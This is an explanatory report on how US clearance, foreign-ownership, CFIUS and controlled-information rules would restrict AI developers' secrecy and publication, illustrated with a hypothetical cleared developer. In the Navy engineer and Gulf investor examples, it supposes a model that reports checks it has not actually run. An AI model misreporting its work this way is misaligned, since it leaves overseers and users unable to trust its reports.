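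The 1954 Act let private industry use some Restricted Data so that companies could build nuclear power plants. An AI law would need a similar provision, or a company might have to stop its own uncleared engineers from working on a model they had built. The law would also have to state separately whether the weights, the method, the test results and the model's answers were secret, since each has a different claim to constitutional protection.

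Finally, the law would need a way to end the secrecy. The 1954 Act lets the government release data when doing so creates no undue risk, but puts no general time limit on nuclear secrets. AI methods go out of date much faster than bomb designs. A short period of secrecy that could be extended only with a judge's approval would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a permanent ban. Officials seeking an extension would have to explain why an old method was still dangerous.

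## Facility clearances for AI developers

An AI company can choose to enter the secrecy system, although Congress has not made private AI research secret. The government must clear the company, and then each employee who needs access, before the company may see classified information. A cleared company must accept inspections and report on its own staff, and its cleared employees sign secrecy agreements that normally last for life. The clearance protects the government's secrets and does not make the company's own inventions classified.

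Nearly all of this happens under the National Industrial Security Program, which began with a 1993 executive order. Its rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026).

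### From sponsorship to clearance

A company needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it for a facility clearance, and cannot apply on its own. It must also need classified information for a legitimate government purpose, such as bidding on or performing a contract. An AI developer that only wanted to read secret reports about foreign hackers would normally not qualify. An agency could still show the reports to individuals it chose, because the program's rules don't limit that power.

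The agency uses a contract security classification specification to tell the company what is secret. The Pentagon issues this specification on a form called the DD 254. The specification must identify the specific elements of classified information in the contract. The company may suggest wording, but the agency decides. Under the DD 254, the company also needs government approval, with some exceptions, before it releases any information about the contract, even unclassified information.

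DCSA then checks that the company is organized and located in the United States, has a record of lawful conduct, and is not under too much foreign ownership, control or influence. The company must also fill three posts with people cleared to the same level as the company, who must be US citizens except in unusual circumstances. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility and cannot delegate accountability for it. The facility security officer supervises the security measures, and a third official runs a program to detect insider threats. One person may hold more than one of these posts.

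DCSA also looks at anyone else who owns a majority of the company or can influence how it is managed. It can require these people to get clearances or let the board formally exclude them from classified information. The board must then affirm that the excluded person will not have access and cannot adversely affect the classified work. Exclusion could let a chief scientist with foreign citizenship keep his job, but it would be harder to show that a founder who controls most of the votes cannot affect the company's classified contracts.

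A developer can also put its government work in a subsidiary, which DCSA considers separately from the parent. This might keep most of the parent's executives out of the clearance process, but DCSA may decide that the parent needs a clearance too, at the same level or higher.

DCSA publishes no processing time for facility clearances. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post on a job board's blog, that the agency handles about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months.

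Individual clearances are faster. By mid-2026 an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 243 days on average and a Secret clearance took 197, according to figures DCSA presented to its advisory committee, as reported by ClearanceJobs. In both cases, officials spent more than half of that time deciding whether to approve the person after the investigation had finished. Older figures often covered only the fastest cases, so they are not comparable. The data may also be poor, since GAO found in a separate review of several agencies that 86 percent of the clearance timeliness data it analyzed were inaccurate. DCSA can grant temporary access while an investigation continues, but not to noncitizens.

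A developer cannot avoid the wait by clearing hundreds of engineers in advance. The rule limits clearance requests to the minimum number of people needed for the work and forbids companies from building up "a cache of cleared employees".

### Reports, inspections and storage

A cleared company must monitor its cleared employees and tell the government what it finds. Its insider-threat program collects information from across the company, which can include personnel files and computer security records. The company must report credible adverse information about a cleared employee, suspicious approaches by outsiders, and any loss of classified information. It must tell the FBI about possible espionage or sabotage at any of its sites. It must also report when an employee no longer wants access to classified information, and why. If an AI researcher left a military project for ethical reasons,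 those reasons could therefore end up in a government file.

DCSA inspects the company, usually with notice but sometimes without. Inspectors may examine any area or container under the company's control. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and the senior management official certifies the result.

DCSA is short of inspectors. GAO counts more than 12,500 cleared facilities, and DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal 2025. At that rate the average facility would get a review about every 32 months, although Pentagon guidance generally calls for one every 12 or 18 months. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late.

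A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval of its safes, rooms and computers before it can keep classified material. About 8,000 cleared facilities store nothing classified, and their employees do classified work at government sites or at other contractors. An AI developer could likewise send engineers to a secure site without getting its own data centers approved for classified material. To train a model on classified documents, it would need an approved classified computer system with enough chips, either its own or someone else's. According to NISPPAC (2026), the program's advisory committee, small contractors and universities can already do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems, which saves them the cost of building their own facilities.

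A facility clearance lasts until DCSA terminates or revokes it. DCSA can terminate it at the company's request or when the company no longer needs access to classified information, and can revoke it if the company can't or won't protect that information. DCSA can also suspend the company from new classified contracts while letting it continue existing ones, if the contracting agency agrees. After finishing a contract, the company must return the government's material, though it may usually keep copies for two years.

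### What cleared employees sign

A cleared employee gets access to classified information only after signing a nondisclosure agreement with the government, usually Standard Form 312. The agreement covers marked and unmarked classified information, including anything the employee only heard. In principle it lasts for life, unless the government releases the employee in writing. The employer cannot waive it because the promise is to the government. Anyone who breaks it can lose the clearance and any money earned from the disclosure, and may face prosecution under separate criminal laws. The form preserves the right to report wrongdoing through legal channels such as an inspector general or Congress.

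Employees who sign Standard Form 312 must check with an authorized official if they are unsure whether something is classified, but they do not have to submit everything they write for review. People with access to sensitive compartmented information, meaning intelligence that could reveal sources or methods, sign a stricter agreement called Form 4414. They must submit any writing, including fiction, that contains or describes such information, or that they have reason to believe derives from it, before showing it to anyone without access. The agency has up to 30 working days to respond.

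An engineer may not have to submit an ordinary machine-learning paper for review under her personal agreement. If the paper mentions the contract, the company still needs approval under the DD 254. The *Snepp* decision shows that courts take a promise to submit writing for review seriously.

### What a clearance leaves unclassified

A facility clearance does not change the ownership-or-control test. Under the program's rule, information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract is eligible for classification only if it meets that test and also incorporates classified information the contractor had already received.

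This condition would help a developer if officials claimed "control" of a commercial model because a copy of its weights was stored on a government network. If the developer had trained the model without any classified information, the weights would not meet the condition. The protection is not very secure, because Obama's order does not include the condition and the Pentagon could remove it from the rule.

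A version fine-tuned on secret documents is different because the company would have produced it under a classified contract. The rule treats putting classified information into a new form as "derivative classification", so the company must carry over the original markings. Weights that could reproduce the documents would almost certainly be classified. It is less clear whether the weights should be classified if the model had learned only the format of a military report, and the rule's definitions do not mention model weights. The DD 254 would need to settle the question before training began.

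A clearance can still delay publication of the company's own research, because a contractor must protect anything it believes may deserve classification until the interested agency decides. Without government ties, the imaginary developer could publish a summary of its network break-in test. Once cleared, it must withhold the result if it believes the result should be classified, even though the agency will probably have to answer that it cannot classify it. Because the duty depends on what the company believes, a cautious security officer could delay a paper that another would release.

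The rule is least clear about rediscovery. One sentence requires contractors to mark information as classified if the government has already classified it, even when they developed it outside a classified contract. Read alone, this would cover an already classified fault that the developer's uncleared testers found independently. The condition about incorporating classified information suggests otherwise, because the testers never had any. The second reading seems better because it fits the limit in Obama's order, but a company that depends on its clearance might not want to test it.

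A cleared company must continue protecting classified information after it appears in the press, and must notify DCSA if an employee downloads it. This creates a problem for AI developers, who collect training data by copying huge numbers of web pages, some of which may contain leaked documents. The notification requirement seems to have been written for people browsing the web, and it is uncertain how DCSA would apply it to an automated crawler.

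### What is public about frontier developers

The clearest public record of a frontier developer's clearance comes from an August 2026 ruling on Anthropic's challenge to its exclusion from government work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts as undisputed fact that DCSA had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic's contract terms already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare at the time, so those restrictions had not prevented a clearance.

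The rule forbids companies to use their clearances for advertising or promotion, but they may advertise jobs that require one. A developer's job listings can therefore suggest that it has a clearance, but they don't show the clearance's level or whether the developer can store secret material.

A developer can also get its model onto classified networks through a partner that is already cleared. Anthropic, the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced such an arrangement for Claude in November 2024. Earlier that year, Microsoft had made OpenAI's GPT-4 available to intelligence agencies on a cloud cut off from the internet. If the partner installs and runs the model, the developer's employees may never need to see anything classified.

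The disadvantage of supplying a model through a partner's platform is that the developer learns little about how the model is used. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through partners' platforms since March 2025. The court found that Anthropic cannot directly see this use. A safeguard in Claude Gov records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's own clearance lets its staff support classified projects, which could include investigating a failure that a partner is not allowed to describe to uncleared people.

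Approval of a cloud system is separate from a facility clearance. In June 2025 the government authorized Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5, which the Pentagon uses for sensitive but unclassified data.

### A developer with 60 cleared employees

Suppose the imaginary developer now has 2,000 employees and a Top Secret facility clearance. It has one contract with the Navy and another with an intelligence agency. Of its 60 cleared employees, 35 work on the Navy contract, 20 work on the intelligence contract, and five are managers or security staff.

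The 60 may share secrets with each other only if the person disclosing the information decides that the recipient needs it for classified work, and the recipient has a high enough clearance and a signed agreement.

| Person | What the person may learn |
|---|---|
| Chief executive, cleared as senior management official | Enough to oversee the classified operations, though intelligence details may need separate approval |
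| Finance chief, excluded by the board | Unclassified costs and schedules |
| Chief scientist, a Canadian citizen, also excluded | Unclassified technical information, if export rules allow it |
| Cleared engineer on the Navy project | The Navy secrets she needs, but not those of the intelligence project |
| Her uncleared manager | Her hours and unclassified results |
| Uncleared engineer with permanent residency | Export-controlled technology, but no secrets |

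The last row shows how much stricter clearance rules are than export rules, which treat permanent residents much like citizens. In rare cases DCSA can give a noncitizen with unusual skills limited access for a specific contract, but never to Top Secret or intelligence information.

The finance chief may have to approve spending on a project without knowing its purpose. The chief scientist may have designed the model the Navy uses, but if the model fails in a way the Navy considers secret, the cleared engineers cannot ask him why. They can give him an unclassified version of the problem if the Navy agrees that it reveals nothing sensitive.

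Ordinary office habits also become risky. An engineer who typed classified information into the company's chat program or its commercial chatbot would be putting it on an unclassified system. Such "data spills" account for most of the 815 contractor security violations that GAO reports for fiscal 2025. If the spill were into the chatbot, the company might have to search its logs and make sure the text never entered its training data.

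After two years the Navy engineer returns to the commercial team. The company ends her access and debriefs her, but her nondisclosure agreement remains in force. She may stay eligible for future classified work, and as long as she does, the company must keep reporting adverse information about her. If the company needs her on another classified project, she can often regain access without a new investigation.

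She can use the general skills she improved on the project, such as writing tests. If the Navy has classified the fact that its version reports checks it has not run when given a certain kind of sonar data, she cannot tell her new colleagues about it. She also should not hint that they should test for it. She can ask the Navy, through the facility security officer, to approve a general warning. If the Navy refuses and her colleagues find the fault themselves, they can probably publish it, but she must not confirm that she has seen it before. A careful company would keep her off the paper so nobody could later claim the finding came from her classified work.

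## Foreign ownership agreements and foreign investment review

Frontier developers have raised part of their money abroad, including from state funds in the Gulf. Two sets of rules limit what these investors may learn. If a company wants classified work, it must satisfy the Pentagon's clearance agency, DCSA, that no foreign investor could access classified information or disrupt the work. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review an investment even if the company has no government contract, and can restrict the investor's access to ordinary commercial technology.

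### When foreign money counts as influence

The eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* defines a company as under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. The definition sets no minimum shareholding, and the power counts even if the foreign interest has never used it.

The company discloses its foreign ties on a government form, and DCSA weighs them together. It considers the size of the stake, whether a foreign government is behind it, that country's record of espionage against the United States, and how sensitive the classified work would be. It also considers foreign loans, contracts and income. A Gulf customer that paid for much of a developer's computing power might therefore count as a foreign influence even if it owned no shares. To remedy this kind of influence,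 the company could refinance a debt or find other customers.

A company under foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) cannot get a clearance until it has put acceptable safeguards in place. One that already has a clearance can usually keep it while it negotiates safeguards in good faith. A cleared company must tell the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) as soon as it starts talks about a foreign takeover, and send a plan for limiting the new owner's influence.

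### The five ownership instruments

DCSA chooses among five main instruments, depending on how much power the foreign investor has.

| Instrument | Foreign investor's power | Change to the board | Limit on classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a seat | None | None |
| Security control agreement | A right to a board seat, but no control of the company | At least one cleared outside director joins | None |
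| Special security agreement | Effective ownership or control | Outside directors join, and the investor's representatives must be a minority | The most sensitive categories need extra approval |
| Proxy agreement | Effective ownership or control | Proxy holders join and cast the investor's votes | None |
| Voting trust | Effective ownership or control | Trustees join and take legal title to the investor's shares | None |

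DSS's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*, an archived page from DCSA's predecessor, gives the example of a British national who owns 10 percent of a company's voting stock but cannot appoint a director. In that case, a board resolution is enough to mitigate the foreign ownership. The board names the shareholder, records the holding, certifies that the shareholder will not have access to classified information, and confirms every year that the arrangement still works.

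A special security agreement gives a foreign owner a direct voice in the business, but the company then generally needs a "national interest determination" before it can get access to Top Secret information, intelligence that could reveal sources or methods, codes and secure communications material, or Restricted Data. Agencies that control some of these categories, such as the NSA for codes, must agree separately and can refuse.

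Proxy agreements and voting trusts restrict the owner more but the company less. The company can compete for any classified contract because the owner no longer runs it. The owner keeps little more than the profits, though it may retain the right to approve a few large decisions, such as a merger, a sale of most of the assets or a bankruptcy filing. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating foreign ownership mitigation commercial space era* ranks the proxy agreement as more intrusive than the voting trust. The regulation treats them almost identically, but the trust formally takes more from the owner because it transfers the shares.

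The outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must be US citizens living in the United States, with clearances at the company's level and no previous ties to the company or the foreign owner. Under every instrument except the board resolution, they sit with the company's cleared officer-directors on a permanent government security committee, which excludes the foreign owner's representatives. The committee oversees the protection of secrets, and its chair must approve the choice of facility security officer.

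DCSA also approves detailed plans to prevent the investor from gaining access. One is a technology control plan for employees and visitors who are not US citizens. Another separates the company's networks and email from the investor's. The company and the investor generally cannot share a physical address.

Under these agreements, the government can reject a proposed trustee or an inadequate plan, demand further safeguards, and withdraw the clearance, but the regulation does not give it a vote on what the company builds, charges or publishes. A developer that could not accept the terms could give up its classified contracts, though it would still have to protect the secrets it had already received.

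### Extending the review to unclassified contracts

Section 847 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020 required the Pentagon to examine foreign ownership of companies with larger contracts that involve no classified information. The Pentagon did not propose a rule until May 7, 2026 (*Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence*, 2026). The rule would apply to certain contracts and subcontracts above $5 million, and *DOD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts* (2026) puts the number of affected firms at up to 37,740.

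A bidder would have to send DCSA the same disclosure form that cleared companies use, with contact details for each beneficial owner (the people who ultimately own or control the shares). Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense contractors must disclose thy owner* (2026) explains that contracting officers could not award a contract until DCSA's system listed the bidder as "eligible". If DCSA found a risk that safeguards could reduce, the bidder would have to agree to put them in place within 90 days.

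How much this affected AI developers would depend on the exemption for commercial products and services, which would normally cover an ordinary chatbot subscription. But according to Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026), a senior official could remove the exemption from a contract that posed a risk because of "sensitive data, systems, or processes", and the proposal gives little guidance on how the official would decide. A contract for a frontier model that reads military logistics data would be an obvious candidate to lose the exemption.

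Public comments closed on July 6, 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have issued a final rule. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defense act would go further and cut the threshold to $500,000. The bill was waiting for a vote of the full Senate when Covington wrote in July.

### What CFIUS can review

CFIUS, a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, can review any transaction that could give a foreign person control of an American business. It can also review some smaller investments in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gains certain rights, such as a board or observer seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. The eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* gives the example of a 4 percent stake that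 comes with the right to observe board meetings. CFIUS could review that investment, but it generally could not review the same stake without special rights.

Most filings are voluntary, although CFIUS can open a case itself, even after the deal has closed. The parties must file at least 30 days before completion in two situations. The first is when a foreign government has a substantial interest in the investor (49 percent or more under the regulations) and the investor is acquiring a substantial interest in one of these sensitive businesses (25 percent or more). A wholly state-owned fund can therefore buy less than 25 percent of a developer without triggering this rule.

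The other situation depends on export controls. The parties must file if the investor is gaining control or one of the special rights, and the business makes a critical technology that it would need a license to export to the investor's home country. They must also file if the business would need a license to export the technology to the home country of anyone with a large enough stake in the investor. In one of the regulation's examples, exports to the buyer's home country need no license, but the parties must file because exports to the home country of a shareholder with 25 percent of the buyer do.

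An unlisted commercial model does not trigger this rule, but a model fine-tuned for a missile probably does, because defense articles count as critical technology and exporting them to nearly any country requires a license. Commerce's June 2026 order to Anthropic may also have triggered it. The CFIUS regulations count emerging technology controlled under section 4817 as critical, and the order relied partly on that section and covered every foreign person. If so, any foreign investor who signed a deal for an Anthropic board seat during the order's 18 days would have had to file with CFIUS. That depends on whether a letter to one company "controls" a technology within the meaning of the CFIUS regulations, which nobody is known to have tested.

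### National security agreements

After receiving a full notice, CFIUS has 45 days for a first review and up to 45 more for an investigation. It can clear the deal, clear it with conditions, or refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it. CFIUS usually imposes conditions through a national security agreement with the parties.

In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS lists the kinds of terms it used that year. Several would work as secrecy rules for an AI company:

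- **Access.** The company may not share certain trade secrets or technical information, and only authorized people may use particular systems or facilities.
- **People.** The government approves a security officer, and sometimes a director or board observer. Visits by foreign nationals may need advance approval.
- **Data.** The company separates its networks, keeps some operations in the United States and tells the government before it moves stored data, so that officials can object.
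- **Monitoring.** Outside monitors and auditors check compliance, and officials can inspect the company.

Some agreements go further and require the company to keep supplying the government for a set period, or to consult officials before certain business decisions. If a company breaks its agreement, CFIUS can impose penalties or reopen the case.

These agreements are fairly uncommon. CFIUS attached measures or conditions to 25 of the notices filed in 2025, about 12 percent, and some were temporary. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) finds that the share of cases cleared with mitigation fell from about 15 percent in 2023 to about 8 percent in 2024. The Trump administration wants to stop using open-ended agreements for investors from adversary countries, but Dechert notes that the decline began before the administration took office. Older agreements still bind companies, and CFIUS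 was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 annual report* (2026).

Federal law forbids the government to publish what the parties file. CFIUS explains in its guidance that this covers even the existence of a filing, its outcome and any resulting agreement, and that people cannot obtain this information through freedom-of-information requests. The information is kept confidential because CFIUS relies on companies to file voluntarily, and they might not if rivals could read about their plans. The confidentiality law does not stop the companies from disclosing what they filed, and the president must announce any decision to block or allow a referred deal. But if a developer and its investor both stay silent, the public may never learn that the government has restricted who can see a model's weights.

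### Gulf money in frontier developers

The main investments are known from company announcements or press reports. MGX, a state-backed technology investor in Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI's October 2024 funding round. That December, xAI named MGX, the sovereign funds of Qatar and Oman, and Saudi Arabia's Kingdom Holding among its investors. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) criticizes Anthropic for having Abu Dhabi as a part-owner while campaigning to keep AI from repressive governments.

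Part of Abu Dhabi's holding came from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which sold most of its Anthropic shares in early 2024. CNBC reported at the time that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, and that a company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund bought the largest block. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic chose to exclude Saudi buyers on its own, so the decision reflects a developer's judgment of the risk and doesn't establish what CFIUS would have required.

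Anthropic got its Top Secret facility clearance despite having foreign investors. It is not publicly known whether DCSA found the company to be under FOCI or, if so, which instrument it used. A board resolution would be the natural choice for a small foreign shareholder without a board seat.

The CFIUS statistics do not show whether any of these investments were reviewed, because CFIUS does not name the companies. Investors from the United Arab Emirates submitted 61 notices from 2023 to 2025, including refilings, and 42 of them concerned finance, information and services, a category broad enough to include AI. A stake without special rights might not have required a filing, so the absence of an announcement proves little about whether a review took place.

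Both reviews could apply to a single investment in the imaginary developer, which now has a Top Secret clearance and a sonar model for the Navy. A state-owned Gulf fund offers to buy 8 percent of the company and asks for one of its nine board seats. DCSA would probably ask for a security control agreement and an outside director. Under that agreement, the fund's director could vote on prices and hiring but could not learn what the Navy does with the model. The sonar model is probably a defense article, so the parties would also have to file with CFIUS.

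CFIUS could then prohibit the fund from seeing the weights or the unpublished training method, although both are unclassified and belong to the company. The researchers could probably still publish the method, because a promise to withhold technical information from the fund does not normally cover information released to the public. But publication might breach an agreement that barred disclosure to any foreign person. The company could still warn customers that its commercial model reports checks it has not run, even though the fund's director would also learn of the fault.

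### US Steel, Intel and the border with nationalization

CFIUS agreements can give the government lasting power over a private company's decisions, as the sale of US Steel showed. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of the company in January 2025. President Trump allowed it that June under a national security agreement that gave the government a "golden share", a single share with special powers and no claim on profits. The company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shift production abroad or cut its promised investment, among other things. The government may also appoint a director.

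Intel is the reverse case. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy about 10 percent of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, mostly using grants it had already awarded. Intel said the stake was passive, with no board seat, governance rights or information rights, and that the government would vote with the board on most matters.

Neither deal amounts to nationalization. The government owns a minority stake in Intel and does not run the company. It can veto certain decisions at US Steel, but Nippon Steel owns the company and managers still run it. The US Steel deal is closer to nationalization, because if the government could veto enough decisions, the managers would have little left to decide.

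A stake like the one in Intel would not meet the ownership-or-control test for classification, since it carries no right even to see the company's information. A golden share in an AI developer might meet the test if it required the president's consent before the company released model weights. Officials could argue that this put the weights under the government's control. The company could answer that a power to block release is not control of the information, just as a veto over closing a steel mill gives the government no control over the recipe for the steel. The company has the better argument if the veto covers only release, but that argument would be much weaker if officials could also decide who inside the company used the weights.

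Proposals for AI companies so far look more like the Intel deal. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. Reuters' *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake* (2026) cites a source who denied any such talks with Anthropic. Senator Sanders's plan for a 50 percent stake with board seats would be much closer to nationalization.

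A golden share would be harder to impose on a frontier developer than it was on US Steel. The government got that share as a condition of approving a foreign takeover, and CFIUS has no such leverage over a company that raises its money at home or sells foreigners only small stakes without special rights.

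## Unclassified but restricted information in defense contracts

A Pentagon contract can stop a company from publishing what it learns even if nothing in the contract is classified and the company has no foreign investors. Some restrictions protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), a government-wide category for sensitive but unclassified material. A separate contract clause forbids a contractor from releasing unclassified information about its work without permission. That clause covers more information than the CUI category does and matters more to an AI developer that wants to publish a test result.

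### What counts as CUI

Agencies once used more than 100 markings for sensitive unclassified material, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*. An executive order replaced them with a single system, CUI, whose rules are in 32 CFR Part 2002. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines CUI as information that the government, or someone else on its behalf, creates or possesses, if a law, regulation or government-wide policy "requires or permits" an agency to control it.

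Agencies have to choose from the National Archives' registry of categories. Several would suit AI work. "Controlled technical information" covers technical information with a military or space application. Other categories cover vulnerabilities in information systems, export-controlled information and companies' proprietary business information. A report on how a model breaks into networks could fit more than one.

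| | Classified information | CUI |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies the label | An official with classification authority, or someone carrying over an existing marking | Any agency employee authorized to handle CUI, following the registry |
| Test | Disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security | A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits control |
| Who may see it | People with a clearance, a signed agreement and a need to know | Anyone with a lawful government purpose, unless the agency sets a narrower limit |
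| How it ends | At a date or event, usually within 25 years | When the agency lifts the control, with no general time limit |

The definition of controlled unclassified information (CUI) is so broad that, according to The Government Contractor (2024), a legal journal, it is easier to explain what CUI is not. The full text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, excludes information that a private entity keeps in its own systems, unless it came from an agency or was created or possessed for one. The rules also bind companies only through agreements with the government, according to the text on FindLaw, so a developer that has signed no such agreement has no duties under them.

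### Security, incident reports and certification

The Pentagon adds its own clauses to contracts through the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Clause 252.204-7012 protects "covered defense information", which is roughly CUI connected with a defense contract. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memo that temporarily replaces part of the DFARS, gives the current definition. It includes information that the Pentagon marks and provides to the contractor and information that the contractor develops in support of the contract, so a developer can create restricted information without receiving any.

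Technical information that may qualify includes data sets, studies, source code and executable code. The definition does not mention model weights, but a version of a model fine-tuned for Navy sonar would probably count, whether officials called it software or data.

A contractor must keep covered defense information on systems that meet 110 security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, hand over any malicious software it isolates, and give the Pentagon access to the affected equipment on request. The government must protect trade secrets in the report. If thieves stole the sonar model, the clause would require the company to tell the Pentagon but not the public.

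The clause applies to commercial products and services, except in contracts solely for off-the-shelf items that the company sells widely and delivers unmodified. An ordinary program might qualify for that exemption, but a model adapted for the Navy would not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers access to a hosted model, which is arguably a service rather than an item.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program checks whether contractors have the security they claim. At Level 1, which covers less sensitive contract information, companies assess themselves. Level 2 is for CUI and requires either a self-assessment or an outside assessment, depending on the contract. At Level 3, government assessors evaluate the company. Contracting officers may not award a contract to a company that lacks the CMMC level the contract requires.

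CMMC's first phase, which relies on self-assessment, began on November 10, 2025, and was still in effect in November 2026. The second phase would have made outside assessments a common condition of contract award that month, but the Pentagon suspended it on July 13, 2026. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* cites official estimates that outside assessments would affect about 76,000 businesses and cost each between $104,670 and $117,768. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) stresses that the security duties themselves did not change.

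A subcontractor may still need certification to satisfy its prime contractor. In a summer survey by the assessment firm Redspin, reported in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026), only 23.3 percent of prime contractors said they were relaxing the second-phase requirements for their subcontractors. Redspin sells assessments, so the survey may overstate demand for certification.

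### Permission to publish

Clause 252.204-7000, *Disclosure of Information* (2016), directly addresses whether a company may publish its own findings, which these security rules do not. It bars a contractor from releasing to outsiders any unclassified information "pertaining to any part of this contract or any program related to this contract". The information does not have to be CUI, and, as with the Army's clause for research contracts, no official has to find that its release would cause harm. Contracting officers include the clause when the company will see or generate unclassified information that may be sensitive and unsuitable for public release.

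The contractor may release information if the contracting officer approves in writing, if the information was already in the public domain, or if it falls under an exception for fundamental research. According to the text on FindLaw, a request for approval must identify the information, the medium and the purpose, and must arrive at least ten business days before the planned release. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's answer. The contractor must also put a similar restriction in its subcontracts, so a small testing firm hired by an AI developer would have to request permission through the developer.

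The research exception relies on National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985 amid worries that the Soviet Union was learning from open American science. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, agencies should classify the research rather than invent a lesser restriction, unless a statute provides one. The directive covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, not proprietary research or product development.

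A company cannot invoke this exception on its own. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the contracting office must negotiate the project's scope with the contractor and the researchers, and the contracting officer must determine in writing that the work is fundamental research. The project also must not involve any covered defense information. A study of why neural networks generalize might qualify, but a test of whether a model can attack a computer network probably would not, particularly if the Pentagon supplied the attack methods.

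Accepting the clause without the exception can also affect a developer's foreign researchers. If the company needs the Pentagon's permission to publish its work, that work probably no longer qualifies for the fundamental research exclusion in Commerce's export rules. The company may need licenses before it can show the unpublished work to some of those researchers.

### Security rules written for AI

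In December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to create a framework to protect against theft, tampering and insider threats, then amend its contracting rules (the DFARS) or take similar action to make contractors follow it. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which are the government's own networks for intelligence, weapons and classified information.

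Section 1513 covers any AI system the Pentagon acquires, along with "all associated components" of its development and deployment. These include the model's weights, source code and training data, details of the methods used to produce it, and the software used to test its trustworthiness. On its face, the section would cover a general commercial model once the Pentagon bought it, including the methods used to train it, even if the developer had invented them years earlier with its own money.

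The section does not forbid a developer to publish that method. However, a company with a duty to protect its training method from theft could hardly post it online, and the Pentagon may have to say which duty prevails. Congress limited the requirements by saying they must be proportional to the risk and, where practicable, narrowly tailored. The Pentagon must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

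As of mid-November 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework or a DFARS rule to implement it. Ferraro (2026) points out in *CMMC For AI?* that Congress set no deadline for finishing them, only a progress report due on June 16, 2026, and that CMMC took years to go from statute to contracts. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to build on existing programs, including CMMC, so the July suspension may delay the framework further.

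A Senate bill would add reporting duties for some Pentagon AI suppliers. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes the proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand. It would cover companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts if they, or the developer of the model they use, have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff and protect model weights, recertify every 90 days, and report any acute national security risk within 72 hours. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee in September.

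The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a subcommittee draft for the fiscal 2027 defense act, proposes a separate program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* warns that developers may become more reluctant to show the government unfinished models.

New federal contracting rules also give officials more information about AI models without requiring disclosure to the public. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes Pentagon guidance that lets officials ask for information about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards. The General Services Administration, which buys for many civilian agencies, has a clause for language models that took effect on October 19, 2026. It requires notice of model changes and security incidents, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI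 Contracting Clause* (2026).

### Enforcement through the False Claims Act

The government enforces the cybersecurity clauses mainly through money. Under the False Claims Act, it can recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Prosecutors argue that a contractor makes such a claim if it bills the Pentagon knowing that it lacks the security it promised.

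On November 3, 2026, the aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace settled for $13 million. The government alleged that they stored covered defense information with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the required standard, lacked security plans for long periods and submitted inaccurate assessments. It did not allege a breach, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

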